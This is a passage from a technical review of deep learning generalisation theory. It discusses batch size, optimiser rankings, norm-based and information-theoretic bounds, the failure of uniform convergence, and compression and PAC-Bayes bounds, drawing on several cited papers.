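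Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, found that the ranking of newer optimisers also changes with batch size. They trained language models on 1.7 billion tokens with five optimisers, tuning each separately at every batch size. SOAP, which adapts its steps using statistics of whole weight matrices, had the lowest validation loss for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, by up to 0.012. At 2 million tokens it fell to third place, 0.021 behind the related method Shampoo. These differences are small, since 0.012 in the loss corresponds to about 1.2% in the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, but they are enough to make a benchmark at one batch size misleading.

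Dang and colleagues also tested 216 rules for adjusting the settings of Muon, another matrix-based optimiser, when the batch grows, and 648 such rules on an image task. No rule was consistently best. In language modelling, the rules they had derived from theory did worse than leaving the settings unchanged at the largest batches.

Their explanation uses a quadratic loss whose curvature and noise differ between directions. In a direction of curvature h, a step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If the steepest direction has curvature 100 and the flattest has curvature 1, a step size of 0.01 is ideal for the steepest direction, and 1,000 steps reduce the distance in the flattest direction to 0.004% of its initial value. A batch 16 times larger allows only 62 steps on the same data, which leave 54% of the initial distance. A larger step size would speed up progress in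 the flattest direction, but above 0.02 the steps diverge in the steepest one.

Newton's method divides each update by the curvature, so it makes equal progress in all directions but amplifies the noise in flat ones. Dang and colleagues prove that SGD can therefore do better with small batches and Newton's method with large ones, even when both use the best step size and momentum.

They found a similar effect in a real language model. Partway through training, they increased the batch from 128,000 to 2 million tokens, multiplied the step size by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes, and compared the loss with that of a run that kept the small batch. In another run, they kept the small-batch updates in only the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the gap in loss over the next 8% of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed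 the gap by at most 3%.

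## Do the bounds give useful numbers for trained networks?

A bound on classification error is vacuous if it is no lower than the error of random guessing, which is 90% on a ten-class task such as CIFAR-10. Most bounds are vacuous for the networks people train. Daniely's bound is too, as the CIFAR-10 estimate above showed.

Testing a network on data it has not seen easily gives a tight bound on its error. With 10,000 held-out images, the true error exceeds the measured error by more than 1.2 percentage points at most 5% of the time. One-pass SGD doesn't need a held-out set, because each batch is new and can be used to test the current weights before updating them. The average error on those batches estimates the expected error of the network that Daniely's algorithm returns, and with 40,000 examples the corresponding margin is 0.6 points.

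But measuring the error doesn't explain it or show how a wider network or a larger batch would change it. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) points out that the error depends on every detail of the learned weights and the data. Theorists therefore look for bounds that use only the training set and the trained network, and hope that the quantities in them explain the error.

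### Norm-based bounds and the size of the training set

Many of these bounds replace the number of weights with their size. Define the margin of an example as the network's output for the correct class minus its largest output for any other class. For a ReLU network with D layers of width m and inputs of length at most B, a typical bound is

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + O( BD√m · P · Δ / (γ√n) ).

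Here P is the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Δ measures how far the weights have moved from their initial values, relative to those norms.

The bounds can grow with the training set, despite the √n in the denominator. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained a deep network 1,024 neurons wide on MNIST, using SGD with one example per step and stopping when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew as n^0.68, because the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4 and P grew in proportion to n. Sixteen times as much data cut the test error by about 70% and made the bounds nearly seven times as large.

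The result depends on the batch size. With 32 examples per step, the bounds fell as n^(−0.23), about half as fast as the test error on a logarithmic scale. With the training set fixed at 16,384 examples, smaller batches lowered the test error slightly but raised the bounds about a hundredfold, so the bounds rank batch sizes in the wrong order. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that noisier updates move the weights further, which fits Keskar and colleagues' observation that small-batch runs end further from their starting point.

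The stopping rule matters too, because the cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the weights away from their initial values throughout training. Stopping at a fixed margin makes runs of different sizes comparable, but a larger training set then needs a longer run. To check whether the loss caused the growth, Nagarajan and Kolter also trained with the squared loss, which has a minimum at a finite distance from the initial weights. The distance and the spectral norms still grew, at roughly n^0.3. Choosing γ as the median training margin slowed the growth of the bounds to n^0.48, but the first term of the bounds alone is then 0.5.

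The bounds were worse for deeper networks. For a network with one hidden layer of 50,000 neurons, the closest case to Daniely's, they fell only as n^(−0.066), while the test error fell as n^(−0.35). If the kernel norm M, which determines how far the weights move in the lazy regime, also grew as n^0.4, Daniely's step term would shrink only as n^(−0.1).

### Why bounding every network at once can fail

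Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, which bounds the generalisation gap for all candidate networks at once. They constructed a linear example in which it must fail. Each input has a few signal coordinates and very many noise coordinates. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n for n training examples. The noise part is Gaussian with a squared length of about 32. Training takes one step of size 1 per example to increase y·h(x). The learned weights are therefore 2nu on the signal coordinates and, on the noise coordinates, the sum of the noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

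Suppose there are 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates. On a new input, the signal contributes 4 to y·h(x) and the noise typically contributes about 1 in either direction, so the classifier errs on fewer than one input in 10,000. On a training input, the weights include that input's own noise vector, which adds another 32. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the labels, the 32 becomes −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets all of these points wrong.

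The reversed data set is exactly as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform bound has to hold for this classifier on nearly all typical data sets, including the reversed one, where its error is 100%. So the bound can't be much below 1, even if it covers only the classifiers that training produces and all of them have tiny test error. Batch size has no effect, since the gradients don't depend on the weights.

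Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 neurons, trained with batches of 64 to tell apart two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points, although the network's test error fell as n^(−0.5). Their argument also applies to PAC-Bayes bounds, but not to one-pass or stability arguments, which don't rely on uniform convergence.

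### Do the measures rank networks correctly?

A numerically useless bound could still depend on the right quantities, in which case networks with a larger bound should have a larger gap between training and test error. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures for this relationship on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main analysis used 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each. The settings were batch size (32, 64 or 128), step size, depth, width, optimiser, weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. They stopped every run at a training cross-entropy of 0.01, because after a fixed number of epochs, differences in training loss would predict much of the gap.

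The score for each measure is its Kendall rank correlation with the generalisation gap. This is 1 if the measure orders every pair of networks correctly, −1 if it orders every pair wrongly, and 0 if it is unrelated to the gap. The table gives the correlation when only one of the seven settings changes, and the average over all seven.

| Measure | Batch size | Step size | Depth | Width | Average of seven |
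|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.91 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.26 | −0.67 | −0.91 | −0.24 | −0.43 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.32 | −0.72 | 0.53 | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| Path norm | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Gradient noise at the end | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.55 | −0.09 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

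The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from the input to the output, then adds up these products over all routes. The sharpness measure in the last row is close to the one Keskar and colleagues proposed. It is large if a small relative change to the weights can raise the training error to 10%. On average, it did slightly better than a measure equal to the true gap plus random errors of about two percentage points, which scored 0.49.

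For batch size, the rule of thumb that the smaller batch has the smaller gap beat every measure in the table. Its correlation was 0.65, which means it ordered about 83% of pairs correctly. But Jiang and colleagues used the same three step sizes for all batch sizes, so the advantage of small batches may partly reflect step sizes that were too small for the larger ones.

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averages because a theory that predicts well in most settings but is always wrong in some is a poor explanation. They looked at the worst case instead. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number images, and varied step size, width, depth, data set and training-set size, but not batch size. For 24 measures, they made 1.6 million comparisons between networks that differed in one setting. Every measure had at least one pair of settings for which it predicted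 the wrong direction of change with every random seed.

Most measures predicted the effect of more training data, although some norm-based bounds grew with training set size for shallow, narrow networks. The effect of width was the hardest to predict, partly because only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference in test performance larger than the noise.

Measures can also change when the network hardly does. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on images of clothing and changed only the optimiser or the step size. Under SGD with momentum, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily with more data. Under Adam with the same step size, it fluctuated around 0.1. Under Adam with a tenth of that step size, it started near 100,000 or above and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error was similar in all three cases.

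They also describe a way to make the weights of a network with normalisation layers arbitrarily large without changing its predictions at any step, by raising the step size exponentially and adjusting the weight decay. Any measure based on the raw size of the weights then grows without limit while the test error stays the same.

A PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. Of the quantities Zhang and Louis highlight, only one tracked both the difficulty of the data and the effect of more examples. It bounds the error by roughly ln(1/P)/n, where P is the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set and n is the number of training examples. If P is e^(−1,000) and n is 10,000, the error is at most about 10%. Zhang and Louis compute P with a Gaussian process, the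 infinite-width limit of a random network, so the bound can't reflect batch size, the optimiser or feature learning.

### Can one bound be tight for every network?

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that part of the problem is unavoidable. If a class of predictors can label some set of d points in every possible way, and there are at most d/2 training examples, then any estimate of generalisation error computed only from the training set and the trained predictor is off by at least about 1/8 for roughly half of all combinations of learning algorithm and data distribution.

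Suppose there are 2,000 photographs with arbitrary labels, and the network perfectly fits the 1,000 it was trained on. It might label all the others correctly, because the algorithm happens to favour exactly this labelling, or it might do no better than coin flips, which gives an error of at least 25% across all 2,000. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so any single estimate of the error is off by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

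Knowing the algorithm does not guarantee an accurate estimate of its error. Suppose an algorithm is given fewer than d examples of a parity of d bits, and it favours a particular family of parities, which it therefore learns well. Sometimes the data fit a parity in the family although the true one lies outside it, and the algorithm's error is then 50% instead of zero. Gastpar and colleagues show that for any estimate of this algorithm's error, even one that uses a full description of the algorithm, there is a parity for which the estimate is off by at least 25 percentage points at least 14% of the time.

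This doesn't prove that any particular bound is loose for a particular network on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a bound needs to be tight in all cases, and they advise that a paper proposing a bound should name the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight.

*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, also gives a positive result. If an algorithm's loss barely changes when several training examples are removed, a tight bound exists for it. This is plausible because one can train without those examples and test on them, and the result carries over to the network trained on everything. The paper also shows that no tight bound exists for certain algorithms that always choose from a fixed set of functions when one of them fits the data. That result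 covers at most √d/10 examples, or 100 if d is a million, and Gastpar and colleagues leave open what happens between √d and d.

### Bounds that contain the batch size

Most of the measures above are calculated from the final weights, so batch size affects them only indirectly. Some theorems instead restrict the batch size itself. According to Nagarajan and Kolter, a bound by Yuanzhi Li and Yingyu Liang for two-layer networks trained on n examples needs batches of at least about √n examples and a step size of about n^(−1.2). With 10,000 training examples, that means batches of at least about 100 and a step size of roughly 0.00002.

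Information-theoretic bounds can contain b explicitly. They rest on the idea that a network which stores little about its particular training examples can't overfit them. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, trace the recent interest to a result by Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky. For a loss between 0 and 1, it bounds the expected gap between training and test loss by

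√(I/(2n)),

where I is the mutual information between the training set and the final weights. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 with 50,000 images, I must be at most 250 natural units, or about 360 bits. The exact weights of a trained network can reveal far more than that, and I can even be infinite.

In 2021, Gergely Neu and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing an imaginary copy of the SGD run with Gaussian noise of size σ added to the weights at each step. The noise hides most of the information about the training data. The bound has a trajectory term for the information that remains and a flatness term for how much the noise changes the loss.

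The trajectory term shows where b enters. Swap one training example for another. The example appears in a given batch with probability b/n, and when it does, it changes the step by about ηg/b, where η is the step size and g is the difference between the two examples' gradients. The information revealed is proportional to the square of that change relative to the noise, so on average it is of order

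(b/n) · (ηg/(bσ))² = η²g²/(nbσ²).

Adding this over T steps and taking the square root gives a term of order (ηg/σ) · √(T/(nb)), the source of the (nb)^(−1/2) in the literature. *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) improves the trajectory term to order (ηg/σ) · √T/n for bounded losses. The batch size cancels for the same reason as in the stability analysis by Lei, Sun and Liu. Xiong, Ding and colleagues list the hinge loss as bounded, but it has no upper limit, so in practice it would have to be clipped.

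How these terms change with batch size depends on what else is held fixed. The number of steps T is the number of epochs times n/b. Substituting for T, with σ and g held constant, gives the following.

| Held fixed as b grows | Term of order √(T/(nb)) | Term of order √T/n |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and step size | falls as 1/√b | does not change |
| Epochs and step size | falls as 1/b | falls as 1/√b |
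| Epochs, with step size proportional to b | does not change | grows as √b |

Experiments contradict the middle row. Keskar and colleagues found larger generalisation gaps with large batches at high training accuracy, as did Jiang and colleagues at a fixed training loss and step size. The flatness term may resolve the conflict. It is about σ² times the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions, while the trajectory term is proportional to 1/σ, so the best σ balances the two. With that σ and a fixed number of epochs, the improved bound rises with b only if the total curvature grows faster than b. Large-batch minima are often sharper, but Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness differently, so their results don't show whether total curvature grows fast enough.

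With the best σ and a fixed number of steps, the older trajectory term gives a bound of order (nb)^(−1/3) and the improved one gives n^(−2/3). For 50,000 examples and batches of 128, these rates are about 0.005 and 0.0007, but the omitted factors are large. After 100 epochs √T is about 200, so with η = 0.1, g = 1 and σ = 0.01 the older trajectory term is about 0.78 and the improved one about 0.04. The improved term would be useful if the flatness term were also small at that noise level, which requires the sum of the curvatures to be at most several hundred.

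Xiong and colleagues keep the flatness term from growing during training by adding the noise only once to each iterate, instead of letting it accumulate over all steps. They report that experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support the tighter bounds. *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization* (2022) describes earlier information-theoretic bounds as often vacuous in realistic settings, dependent on modified training algorithms or hard to compute. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give an example in which a stability bound predicts that an algorithm generalises but most information-theoretic bounds do not.

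### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

The bounds that beat guessing come mostly from PAC-Bayes bounds, which compare a distribution over trained weights with a distribution fixed before seeing the data, and from the related compression bounds. If a network can be written down in C bits using a code chosen in advance, then with 95% confidence its test error exceeds its training error by at most about √((0.69C + 3)/(2n)). With 50,000 images, keeping this below 10 percentage points requires a description of at most about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy optimised a network with random noise in its weights and obtained bounds of 16% to 22% on its test error for a two-class version of MNIST, when the actual test error was about 3%. In 2019 Wenda Zhou and colleagues obtained a bound of 96.5% for a compressed ImageNet network, compared with 99.9% for guessing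 among 1,000 classes. In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues reported a bound of about 12 bits per token for a language model the size of GPT-2, compared with 15.6 for uniform guessing.

These figures apply to the compressed or noisy network, not to the one that SGD produced. Zhang and Louis examined the 2022 compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, then the tightest available. They found that the compressed network's training error was large and rose towards its test error as n grew, while the complexity term hardly changed. So the bounds were tight largely because compression had made the network worse at fitting its training data, which the original could fit almost perfectly.

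A bound of this kind applies to a network that has already been trained. If training stopped too early or the network was too narrow to learn the task, the training error in the formula would be high, but the bound would still be correct. It therefore doesn't determine in advance how many steps, neurons or examples per batch are enough. Daniely's theorem does specify these before training starts, but only for a given kernel norm M.
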